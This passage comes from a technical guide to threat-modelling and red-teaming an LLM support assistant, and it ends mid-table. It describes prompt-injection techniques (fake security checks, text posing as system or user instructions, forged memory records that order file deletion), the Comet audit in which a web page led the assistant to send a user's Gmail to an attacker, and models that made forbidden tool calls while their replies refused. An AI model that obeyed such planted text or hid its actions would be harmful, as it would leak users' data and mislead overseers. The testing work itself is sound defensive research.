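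MITRE ATLAS is more detailed and more useful for designing tests. It groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques, only six of them specific to LLMs. By version 5.0.0, from September 2025, ATLAS had grown to 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, with new entries for agents, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). That version also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique graded "feasible", for example, has been shown to work in a research or academic setting. An assessor can use the grades to separate attacks carried out against real systems from those known only in the laboratory.

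MITRE has started turning the catalogue into tests. Its *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes early playbooks for imitating attacks, including prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets the tester choose the model. In another project, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques and looked for the ones that attackers depend on. A control against one of these techniques could block several attacks at once.

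Attack-defence trees show how steps combine. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are ways to reach it. An OR branch needs only one of its steps, while an AND branch needs all of them. Each defence is attached to the steps it makes harder. In an example from *Every Component Passed Review* (TROOPERS, 2026), the attacker's goal is to get a poisoned answer to a user. The attacker first has to plant content in the document collection the system searches, such as through a partner's feed or a public document.

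Attack trees take time to draw and get large, so it makes sense to start with the data-flow diagram, check it against STRIDE and the two OWASP lists, look up test techniques in ATLAS, and draw a tree only for the few attacker goals that would do the most damage.

### Scoring a path with several steps

Each path in a tree can be given a number. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this for an assistant that uses health records to answer questions from patients and clinicians. In one of the paper's trees, the attacker's goal is to interfere with medical procedures. On the prompt-injection path to that goal, the attacker first gains control of the text that reaches the model and then delivers a harmful prompt.

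They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. It includes an exploitability score, which is higher for easier attacks:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV (attack vector) depends on how close the attacker has to get, and an attack over the network scores highest. AC (attack complexity) scores higher if the attack needs no special conditions, PR (privileges required) if it needs no existing access, and UI (user interaction) if no legitimate user has to do anything. The assistant is still at the design stage, so nobody has found flaws in it. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore look for a similar published flaw in other software and use its values.

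There are five ways to complete the first stage:

| Way to control the text | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 |

The attacker needs only one of these, so the stage gets the highest of their scores, 3.89. The second stage, delivering the prompt, also gets 3.89. Both stages have to succeed, so the path gets the lower of the two scores, which is also 3.89. Damage counts only at the goal. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the harm to the integrity of medical advice as high, which is 0.56 in CVSS, and multiply that by 6.42 to get 3.60. Adding 3.60 to 3.89 and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10.

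The arithmetic is easy to follow, but several of the inputs are doubtful. According to the table, infecting somebody else's computer is easier than typing a harmful prompt into one's own account. This is because the borrowed flaw for a malicious user requires an account, while those for a hijacked computer require no privileges. For a public service where anyone can register, the order should surely be reversed.

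The score for delivering the prompt is even weaker. Its complexity rating is the most common one among the five ways of completing the first stage. Four of those are simple, so the injection is rated simple too. But whether a model follows a planted instruction depends mainly on the model, the wording and the surrounding prompt. CVSS has no factor for how often an attack works, so a model that follows the instruction once in a hundred attempts could get the same score as one that follows it ninety times.

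Nagaraja and Bahsi also use the scores to compare defences. They assume that paraphrasing or cleaning up the input makes an injection complex, which lowers the path's score from 3.89 to 2.22. Strengthening all five parts of the first stage lowers it to 1.62. They did not run attacks to measure either effect, so the second option's lower score comes from the values they assigned.

Adding human approval and input guardrails to the five stronger defences leaves the score at 1.62, because the path's score is the lower of its two stage scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid duplicating protection, though they recommend human approval as a safeguard for serious actions. The rule works less well for controls that sometimes fail. If two independent controls each stop half of attacks, only a quarter get past both, but a score based on the harder step would not reflect that improvement.

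Earlier evidence suggested that CVSS separates attacks on LLMs poorly. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks with CVSS and three other schemes and found little variation. Three LLMs assigned the scores and the researchers reviewed their reasoning, so the raters may account for some of the similarity. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that scoring whole paths restores the differences, but many of their own paths also score around 7.5. They attribute this to having chosen serious attacks over the network with no defences in place, and warn that equal scores do not mean equal risks.

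The tree is worth keeping even if the scores are not, because it shows which steps several attacks share, and each step can become a prediction. For example, a test could refute the prediction that the model will request the refund in at least five of 50 attempts, and the measured rate can then replace the guess. No test could refute a score of 7.5 for a path.

### How many known flaws a threat model finds

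A threat model's completeness is hard to judge because nobody has a full list of a real system's flaws. Analysts usually compare the model with an expert's, but the expert may have missed flaws too. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) instead used software that its makers had deliberately filled with flaws. Their main test application was VulnBank, a banking application with 63 known flaws, 10 of them in its AI customer support.

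The researchers compared two tools. The Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool is a conventional program that applies STRIDE to a data-flow diagram. ThreMoLIA, which they built, gives an LLM the diagram and threat lists such as STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists. The LLM was GPT-5, and they ran each configuration three times and combined the results. Neither tool received the list of known flaws. An expert later used that list to decide whether at least one predicted threat described each flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

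| Tool and configuration | Flaws covered, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool | 35 (55.6%) |
| ThreMoLIA, diagrams only | 46 (73.0%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with project documentation | 54 (85.7%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with more project documentation | 52 (82.5%) |
| ThreMoLIA, last two configurations merged | 58 (92.1%) |

Microsoft's tool covered every flaw in session management and in the part of the application that runs in the user's browser, but it missed all 10 AI flaws, all of which ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered. ThreMoLIA also did better on the other 53 flaws, where its merged result covered 48 and Microsoft's tool covered 35. On the second application, a cloud system called AzureGoat with seven known flaws, ThreMoLIA covered all seven and Microsoft's tool covered four.

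The fairest comparison on VulnBank is probably 46 to 35, because both tools were working from diagrams. ThreMoLIA's higher figures came from runs with extra documents, and the 58 also required two sets of runs. More documentation did not always help. If the merged result pools the two lists of threats, the configuration with less documentation found six flaws that the other missed, and the one with more documentation found four that the first missed. An assessor who uses an LLM to draft a threat model should therefore run it more than once with different material.

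The study has other limits. It covered only two applications, and the researchers were testing their own tool. GPT-5's training data may have included material about both applications. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design. The expert also had to judge whether a broadly worded threat matched a specific flaw, and lenient matching would raise the scores.

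The score doesn't penalize false alarms, which is the biggest problem for anyone planning tests. A tool that listed every conceivable threat would cover all 63 flaws. Adamov and colleagues say that an automatic check removes threats the LLM has made up, and they argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. That is reasonable for a brainstorming aid, but a tester with only a week needs to know whether the 58 flaws came from a list of 80 threats or 800, and the coverage figures don't show this.

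## Attacking the system and recording what it does

To test a prediction, the assessor carries out the attack it describes on a copy of the system and records how far each attempt gets. One prediction about the marketplace was that a seller with an accomplice can use a delivery note to obtain a €300 refund for undamaged goods. To test this, the assessor needs an invented seller, an invented customer and a payment service that moves no real money.

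### Setting up the test

The copy should have the same model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and filters as the live assistant. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested browser agents, which read and act on web pages for a user. They ran each test in a sandbox containing pages, tools, files, messages and made-up private data, and reset it to the same starting point before every attempt. The marketplace should also reset its copy before each attempt, because a refund paid in one test could make the payment service reject the next one.

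Invented data also makes leaks easy to spot. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, planted recognisable fake personal information in the results their tools returned, then searched the models' replies for it. If every invented customer has a unique address, an address in a reply shows whose record leaked.

The test attacker should have only the access specified in the prediction. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests shopping agents against sellers and reviewers, who cannot rewrite a page's structure, read the agent's hidden state or collude with the platform. It argues that benchmarks with more powerful attackers overstate the threat. The marketplace's tester should therefore type the delivery note into the ordinary seller form.

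A failed attack may mean that the assistant is secure, or only that the copy is broken. *Harness Matters* (2026) counts a failure as a defence only if the agent can complete the same interaction for a harmless purpose. For the refund, the tester first files an honest ticket about damaged goods and checks that €300 reaches the ledger. The tester also writes in a delivery note that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour, then asks the assistant where the parcel is. If it can't say, it may not be reading the notes.

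The tester also has to confirm that each control is on. A ticket that the input filter should clearly block should produce an entry in its log, and a €501 request sent directly to the payment service should fail. *ceLLMate* (2025) uses this approach to test a system that restricts browser agents. Its 12 scripts carry out the attacker's goals directly, as if the attacker had already taken over the model. The scripts can test an enforced control without an attack that fools the model.

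Testers should also measure how often each attack works with the control off. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a set of fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence in place, so any filter added to that system would have looked nearly perfect. Comparing results with the control on and off also helps with diagnosis later.

The prediction defines the harmful effect, but published tests differ in what they count as success. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker's goal is not achieved. This is cautious, but it gives higher success rates than counting only completed goals. The marketplace's tester counts only the refund as success and logs anything short of it separately.

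Some of this work can be automated. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that maps an agent's code and safeguards, traces paths to dangerous operations from places where outsiders can write, and generates an attack for each path. The program runs the attacks in a controlled environment with the agent's original safeguards on, then checks tool calls, logs and changed data for violations. On five popular open-source agents, it found an average of 14 paths each and confirmed 62.86% of them, for a total of 44 vulnerabilities. Safeguards may have blocked some of the remaining paths, but others may just have needed a better attack.

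### Four stages to log

An attack on the assistant passes through four stages, and the tester needs evidence for each.

| Stage | Evidence | Likely reason if it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the attack | The full text sent to the model, including the delivery note | The lookup failed, or a filter removed the note |
| The model proposes an action | The tool request, with its order number and amount | The model ignored or refused the instruction |
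| The system allows the action | The payment code's decision and the rule it applied | An enforced control blocked the request |
| The effect occurs | The payment ledger | A later check or a fault stopped the payment |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the same journey into eight stages and suggests what to log at each. For a retrieved document, the log would include its source and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text). For a tool result, it would record whether the fields have the expected type and length, and where the result appears in the prompt. The hash is particularly useful for delivery notes, because a seller could change a note after the attack and leave the tester with the wrong text.

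Evidence from the first stage helps show that the attack caused the effect. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) requires evidence that the agent encountered the injection and that the injection led to the intended effect. A difference from a harmless run is not enough, because a model can act differently on each run. Even with this rule, a final review by people and a model rejected 14 apparent successes against the coding agent Claude Code and 15 against Codex, another coding agent.

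The second and third stages show whether the model or the code provided the protection. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models forbidden requests under three arrangements: no monitoring, logging only, and code that blocked forbidden tool calls. Blocking reduced leaks of personal information for all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. An assessor who recorded only the final effects would have seen a fairly safe system without knowing that its safety depended on the blocking code, which somebody might remove in the next redesign.

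An attack's effects can also appear late. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies planted instructions that lie dormant until a later message triggers them, and measures success both when the model first reads the text and after the trigger. If the assistant keeps summaries of earlier tickets, the tester should open another ticket after the attack and keep logging. The same paper warns that changes in stored data are a noisy sign of success, because harmless tool calls change data too. An order lookup might update a "last viewed" field, so the tester has to look for the specific refund, not just any change.

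### Records that do not depend on the model

The conversation is the easiest record to collect, but it can badly misrepresent what the system did. Cartagena and Teixeira found interactions in which a model refused a request in its final reply after it had already made the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt stressed safety, and at least once with every model. A tester who read only the replies would have scored all 219 interactions as safe. The tools were mock-ups that returned sensitive data to any caller, so the count measures attempts, not real harm.

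*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared separate runs of matched requests, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in plain chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available, depending on the model. The five models were fairly small or old by late 2026, so these rates may not apply to the best current ones. Still, the results show that testing the rented model in chat gives only weak evidence of how an assistant that can pay refunds will behave. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) likewise concludes that a written refusal cannot prove that the model didn't make the tool call.

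Attackers may also make the agent's reply look normal. The security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, with successes against every model.

A control's own log has a different weakness because it covers only what reached the control. The marketplace's input filter could show a clean log all week while instructions bypassed it in delivery notes. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) checks a control's claimed coverage against an independent record of what the system did.

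For the assistant, the independent records are the requests that arrive at each tool, the network traffic, and the order database and payment ledger before and after the test. The network traffic matters for the outside-image attack, in which the customer's browser sends data to a stranger's server, because neither the model's reply nor the order database would show whether the browser made that connection. A ticket number and an accurate clock let the tester match entries across the records.

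### Fixed attacks, human testers and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for checking that old vulnerabilities are still fixed, but it becomes outdated. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that the original attacks in WASP, a well-known benchmark for web agents, no longer succeeded against recent models, so the researchers had to strengthen them before comparing defences. Evaluators at NIST concluded that tests need to be adaptive, because red teaming can reveal new weaknesses after developers have dealt with the known attacks.

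*PIPETTE* (2026) separates two meanings of "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries something, watches the result and tries again. The seller with an accomplice could be iterative-adaptive without being defence-adaptive, since they need only send notes and tickets until a refund arrives.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. They used automated search, trained attack models and a competition with more than 500 people, and got past most of the defences over 90% of the time. Two defences that reword or mark up the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of attacks adapted to the defence. For a model trained to resist injections,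 the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters they tested let through 71%.

Chen and colleagues started with injections, most of which they had found on real websites. They allowed up to 64 attempts at each task, the first with the original text and the rest with versions that a program revised in response to the agent's behaviour. The table shows the rounded share of 1,024 tasks on which the attack reached its goal. The last two columns separate attacks meant to change the agent's answer from attacks meant to change data.

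| Model | Original text | After revision | Revised, answer | Revised, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The original text was tried once on each task and the revised attacks many times, so part of the increase may come from the extra tries rather than better wording. An attacker also gets extra tries unless the marketplace limits them. The last two columns matter more for the assistant. A refund changes data, so an assessor who used the overall figure for Claude Sonnet 5 would overestimate the risk of a fraudulent refund and underestimate the risk of a misleading answer.

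The result also depends on the attacker's capability. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents searched for injections and shared notes on what worked. The target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the search with up to 150 attempts per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, the target resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after the full 320. A tester with only the weaker attackers could have reported a perfect score, so a report of no successful attacks means little unless it states which attacker was used and how many attempts it had.

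These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a finished product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model and gave the attacker harmless goals, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. They did this to measure whether the model follows planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. In a smaller trial against an older model with those defences on, their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with 2 of 80 for a publicly available attack program.

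Adapting an attack does not always make it much more successful. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptation raised the attack's success rate from 15.9% to 80.6% against one defence, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% against another that was already weak. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed ones, because its rules forbade reusing the original wording. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones, far below the rates Nasr and colleagues found. It therefore makes sense to run the fixed attacks first, then the adaptive ones, and keep whichever result is worse.

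People still find attacks that programs miss. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined results of many people against those of one program, and the programs have improved since 2025. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human red teaming may be nearing its limit, because attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But that result comes from replaying a fixed set of old attacks against new models, so it doesn't show what the same people could do if they tried again.

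*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that human testing is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and that testers overlook some attack routes. The review also calls for attacks that fit the application. A banking chatbot needs to be tested with banking attacks, and success rates from unsuitable attacks can be misleading.

An adaptive attack program can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with one, but the program never received a signal about which attempts were getting closer, so it had no basis for improving. The paper does not count the failure as evidence of robustness.

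Adaptive attacks are most useful against controls that depend on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against an adaptive attacker in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary code that checked replies before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The task suited such a filter because the researchers knew exactly which secrets they had hidden. For the marketplace, the prompt rule on damaged goods deserves most of the adaptive testing, while the €500 limit needs only a few well-chosen requests.

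### The audit of Perplexity's Comet browser

A public example of testing from a threat model is the audit of Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Its maker, the AI search company Perplexity, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine it before launch. The firm tested Comet in April 2025 and described the tests in February 2026 in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

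The auditors divided the system into two trust zones: the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools created paths between the zones because they could fetch web pages, control the browser and search its history. The auditors therefore predicted that an attacker could use the tools to take private data from sites where the user was logged in, or act as the user.

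They then built web pages to test the prediction and found four families of technique that worked:

- Instructions posing as guidance on how to summarise the page.
- Fake security checks.
- Text posing as instructions from the system.
- Text posing as a request from the user.

Trail of Bits describes five exploits, some of which combined techniques. In each, a user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant collected the user's email from Gmail and sent it to the attacker's server. The assistant could reach the email because the browser was already logged in. In one exploit, a trivial change of wording determined whether the assistant followed the text or recognised it as fraudulent. A tester who tried only the wording that the assistant recognised would have recorded a successful defence.

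The threat model's outline, the techniques, the exploits and a video of one exploit are public. The post leaves out the full audit report, success rates, the number of attempts and any list of attacks that failed. It says that many of the techniques were particularly effective in combination, but gives no figures for this. The audit therefore shows that a web page could obtain a user's email, which is enough to refute a claim that this cannot happen, but it does not show how often an attack would succeed.

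The post also doesn't list the controls Comet was supposed to have. Readers can compare the prediction with the observed behaviour, but they cannot tell whether a control failed or was never built.

Perplexity's security lead says in the post that the work helped the company close these gaps before launch. On August 20, 2025, about a month after the launch, the rival browser company Brave disclosed another indirect prompt injection that its researchers had found in Comet. Chaikin and Sahib describe it in *Agentic Browser Security*. According to Tom's Hardware, Brave said that Comet passed page content to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. PPC Land counts reports from several security organisations between August and October. The threat model had covered this kind of attack, so the later reports do not show a gap in it. Trail of Bits' post does not discuss these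 reports, so it is unclear whether the first fixes were too narrow or a later version of Comet made the attack possible again.

### Attacks that the threat model left out

If testers attack only the paths in a threat model, they will miss any path it leaves out. Suppose the marketplace's customers can attach photographs to tickets and the LLM can read any writing in them, but nobody put the photographs in the data-flow diagram. The analysts then make no prediction about the photographs, and the testers don't try attacking through them. Every prediction could turn out correct while the system remained open to attack, which would make the threat model look more complete than it is.

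The marketplace can reduce this problem by reserving part of the testing time, perhaps a fifth, for people who have not seen the threat model. No study establishes the right share, and a system with a new kind of input probably needs more. These testers should get the rules of engagement and a list of harmful effects, but not the diagram. If they obtain a refund through a photograph, the analysts should look for other inputs missing from the threat model.

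Unguided testing is inefficient, however. In one experiment in *PI-Hunter* (2026), a program that used feedback to direct its exploration found 83.4% of the malicious sources hidden in an agent's environment, compared with 25.5% for the baseline. Testers without a diagram may spend days testing the chat box and never learn that sellers write delivery notes. They also tend to begin with attacks they know from other systems, so they may miss some of the same problems as the analysts.

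Monitoring after release can detect attacks that neither group imagined. Chen and colleagues gathered pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and kept 58,036 on which a panel of models found an injection. They saw three types of attack so often on real sites that they added them to an earlier list. These were fake policy updates, fake verification requests and attempts to override preferences. The fake verification requests resemble the fake security checks that Trail of Bits had used in April 2025, so a published list can omit attacks that testers already know.

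This kind of monitoring can miss attacks too. The collection began with pages that a classifier or one of 25 text patterns had flagged, so it left out any attack that neither recognised. Monitoring also finds an attack only after somebody has tried it, which may have harmed a customer. Zhang and colleagues accept this, arguing that operators should expect some attacks to succeed and keep the logs needed to investigate them.

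The marketplace can catch some unrecognised attacks by checking a random sample of paid refunds each week, whether or not any filter flagged the ticket. A reviewer who finds a refund for goods that arrived intact can trace it back through the four stages. But a random sample will usually miss a rare attack, and an accomplice who sends a convincing photograph of somebody else's broken vase may also fool the reviewer.

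## Why the comparison is harder than for deterministic software

When a customer asks the marketplace's assistant about an order, the order service compares the order's owner with the logged-in account. This check is deterministic, meaning that the same account and order always give the same result, so a tester who sees it refuse a request today can expect it to refuse the same request tomorrow. The tester can't expect this consistency from the model, which may ignore an instruction in a delivery note on Monday and follow the same instruction on Tuesday.

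Ordinary software isn't always this predictable. If two refund requests arrive at once, each may read the order's refund total before the other updates it, and both may go through. Programmers call this a race condition. A check can also depend on hidden state, such as an outdated copy of a customer's permissions, or on an incomplete specification, like the marketplace's unclear €500 limit. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, write that conventional programs can behave unpredictably when they run tasks at the same time or rely on outside services, but that engineers can usually control this. The payment service, for example, could lock an order while it processes a refund, but no comparable fix makes a model follow its system prompt every time.

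### Different answers to the same text

A model generates text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable one, so the same input should produce the same output.

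*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) reports that a prompt can produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a group, even at temperature zero. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several requests together and that the size of the group can change the order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. Other customers' traffic could therefore affect whether an assistant requests a refund.

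Whoever controls the server can remove much of this variation. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), identical requests produced identical outputs when they were sent one at a time, without reusing stored work from earlier requests. But the marketplace rents its model and cannot choose how the provider groups requests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with the random choices fixed, the outputs still diverged at a small number of positions.

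*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the noise barely changes token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack that the model almost always refuses will probably give steady results, while a borderline attack may succeed in one run and fail in the next. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence for any of the three records.

### Wording, meaning and the number of possible inputs

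Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same text would be hard to assess, because an attacker can change the text. One exploit against the Comet browser stopped working when Trail of Bits corrected the exploit's spelling mistakes. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested whether agents would delete files because a forged record in their memory told them to. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a record full of official-looking headers and urgent language, but it obeyed a calm request with no claim of authority in 84% of trials, and it obeyed a request that appealed to a consensus in every trial. The order service doesn't have this weakness because it compares two account numbers and never reads the customer's reasons.

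Mixing instructions and data makes this worse. Ordinary database software can keep a command separate from whatever a customer types, but a prompt has no such separation. Even a sentence telling the model to treat delivery notes only as data is a control that the model has to interpret. Leong points out that a model cannot verify a claim of authority from the text that contains it. Filters that look for suspicious wording do not solve the problem, because attackers can change the formatting, characters or language and keep the meaning (Natanzi and Tang, 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*). The control record must therefore specify which injected instructions a filter blocks and how often.

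Natural-language rules also lack exact meanings. If the assistant refunds a vase that arrived intact in a crushed box, the tester may call it a violation of the damaged-goods rule and the support team may disagree. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same problem in a published set of supposedly forbidden requests. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests on political activities, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be allowed for two. The study that used the set had reported success rates above 80% on these ten against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are weak evidence that either model broke the policy. The marketplace should settle cases like the crushed box before testing, because otherwise the prediction has no fixed meaning.

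Finally, nobody can divide the possible inputs into a manageable number of groups that the model treats alike. A tester can check the €500 limit with amounts just below, at and just above €500, because the code treats all larger amounts alike. Sentences have no such dividing lines. Ma and colleagues think the usual measures of test coverage, which count the paths that tests take through a program's code, are of limited use for a model. They suggest grouping prompts by meaning and testing each group. This could reveal that the testers never tried a polite delivery note or one in Polish, but it can't show that the model treats every polite note alike.

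### What 200 failed attacks can show

For the parts of the system that depend on the model, a stated control becomes a rate, a prediction needs a threshold, and an observation becomes an estimate. Here is how the entries for two controls might differ:

| Record | Ownership check in the order service | Prompt rule on damaged goods |
|---|---|---|
| Stated control | Blocks every request for another customer's order | Stops at least 99% of planted refund instructions |
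| Prediction | A customer cannot open another customer's order | Fewer than 1% of attempts produce a refund |
| Observation | The service refused each kind of request tested | No refunds in 200 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5% |

The 1.5% comes from asking how high the success rate could be without making 200 failures surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all 200 fail is (1 − p)^200. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

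p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.49%.

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, 200 failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. The forty hostile tickets that the marketplace's filter stopped would give a bound of 7.2%.

The observation in the table therefore does not establish the prediction beside it. The testers would need 299 failed attacks in a row to support a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support a rate below 0.1%. The bound also covers only attacks like the ones they tried, so a cleverer attack could succeed more often.

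A low success rate per attempt may still be dangerous because attackers can try again. The probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 100 attempts, this is about 63% at a 1% success rate and 78% at the upper bound of 1.49%. So 200 failed attacks are compatible with a system that a persistent seller would probably break within 100 attempts. Without changing the model, the marketplace can lower this probability by limiting the number of tickets per order.

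Attack success rates are comparable only if each attack gets the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are attacks that make a model break its own safety rules. One scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first counted as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was scored on one response. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, a request has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In their own test on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, repeating plain harmful requests 50 times each at a high temperature produced at least one success for 83% of the requests. That is close to the 88% that the original study reported for its best jailbreak, although the two studies used different graders.

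### When attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In real attacks the chance usually varies, so repetition helps the attacker less than the formula suggests. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the second figure would be almost 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the success rate of attacks on the earlier Fable 5 rises from 0.6% for one attempt to 6.5% for 15, while the formula would give 8.6%.

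In an extreme case, one delivery note in 100 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%, and a seller who picks one note and keeps resending it also has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding. Each different note the seller tries raises that chance.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict the effect of many attempts from a smaller test. They try each harmful request n times and record the share S that succeeded at least once. Their estimate for a larger number of attempts, N, is

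1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α.

The number α comes from fitting a curve to the success rates of individual requests, and it is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, the estimated share that succeed within 1,000 attempts is 76% when α is 0.4, but 52% when α is 0.1.

In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. One attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can mislead. Their prediction method assumes that a request's chance of success stays fixed, which would not be true of an attacker who learns from each failure.

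Dependence creates a different problem for the tester, because related attempts contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose the 200 failed attacks consisted of 20 delivery notes, each sent ten times. If a note that fails once nearly always fails, the nine repeats add little. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if repeats are as informative as new notes and 1 if they add nothing. For m repeats of each note, the effective number of attempts is roughly

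200 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten repeats of each of the 20 notes and a correlation of 0.75 between repeats, the 200 attempts are equivalent to about 26 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1.5% to about 11%. Leong measured correlations from 0 to 0.97, depending on the model. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no successes, so the cautious choice is to count only the 20 notes, which gives a bound of 14%. Even the notes may be too similar to count as independent if one person wrote them all. It makes sense to use most of the attempts for new wordings and to repeat a few to see how much the results vary.

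### One set of trials with three success rates

The definition of success can matter more than this arithmetic. In Leong's main experiment, each agent had a tool for deleting folders, a stored record with an instruction to preserve a project folder, and a forged record with an instruction to carry out a cleanup. Leong wrote 50 versions of the forged record and tried each one ten times on each of 29 models, which left 14,294 trials after errors were excluded.

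Before collecting the data, Leong had decided to count a trial as a success if the agent called the tool on a path that contained the project folder's full name. But none of the forged records named a folder, and the agents mostly chose the parent folder. Deleting the parent would normally delete the project folder inside it, yet the rule treated these calls as harmless. Leong therefore scored the same trials in two more ways:

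| What counts as success | Average rate across models | 95% interval | Models above 5% |
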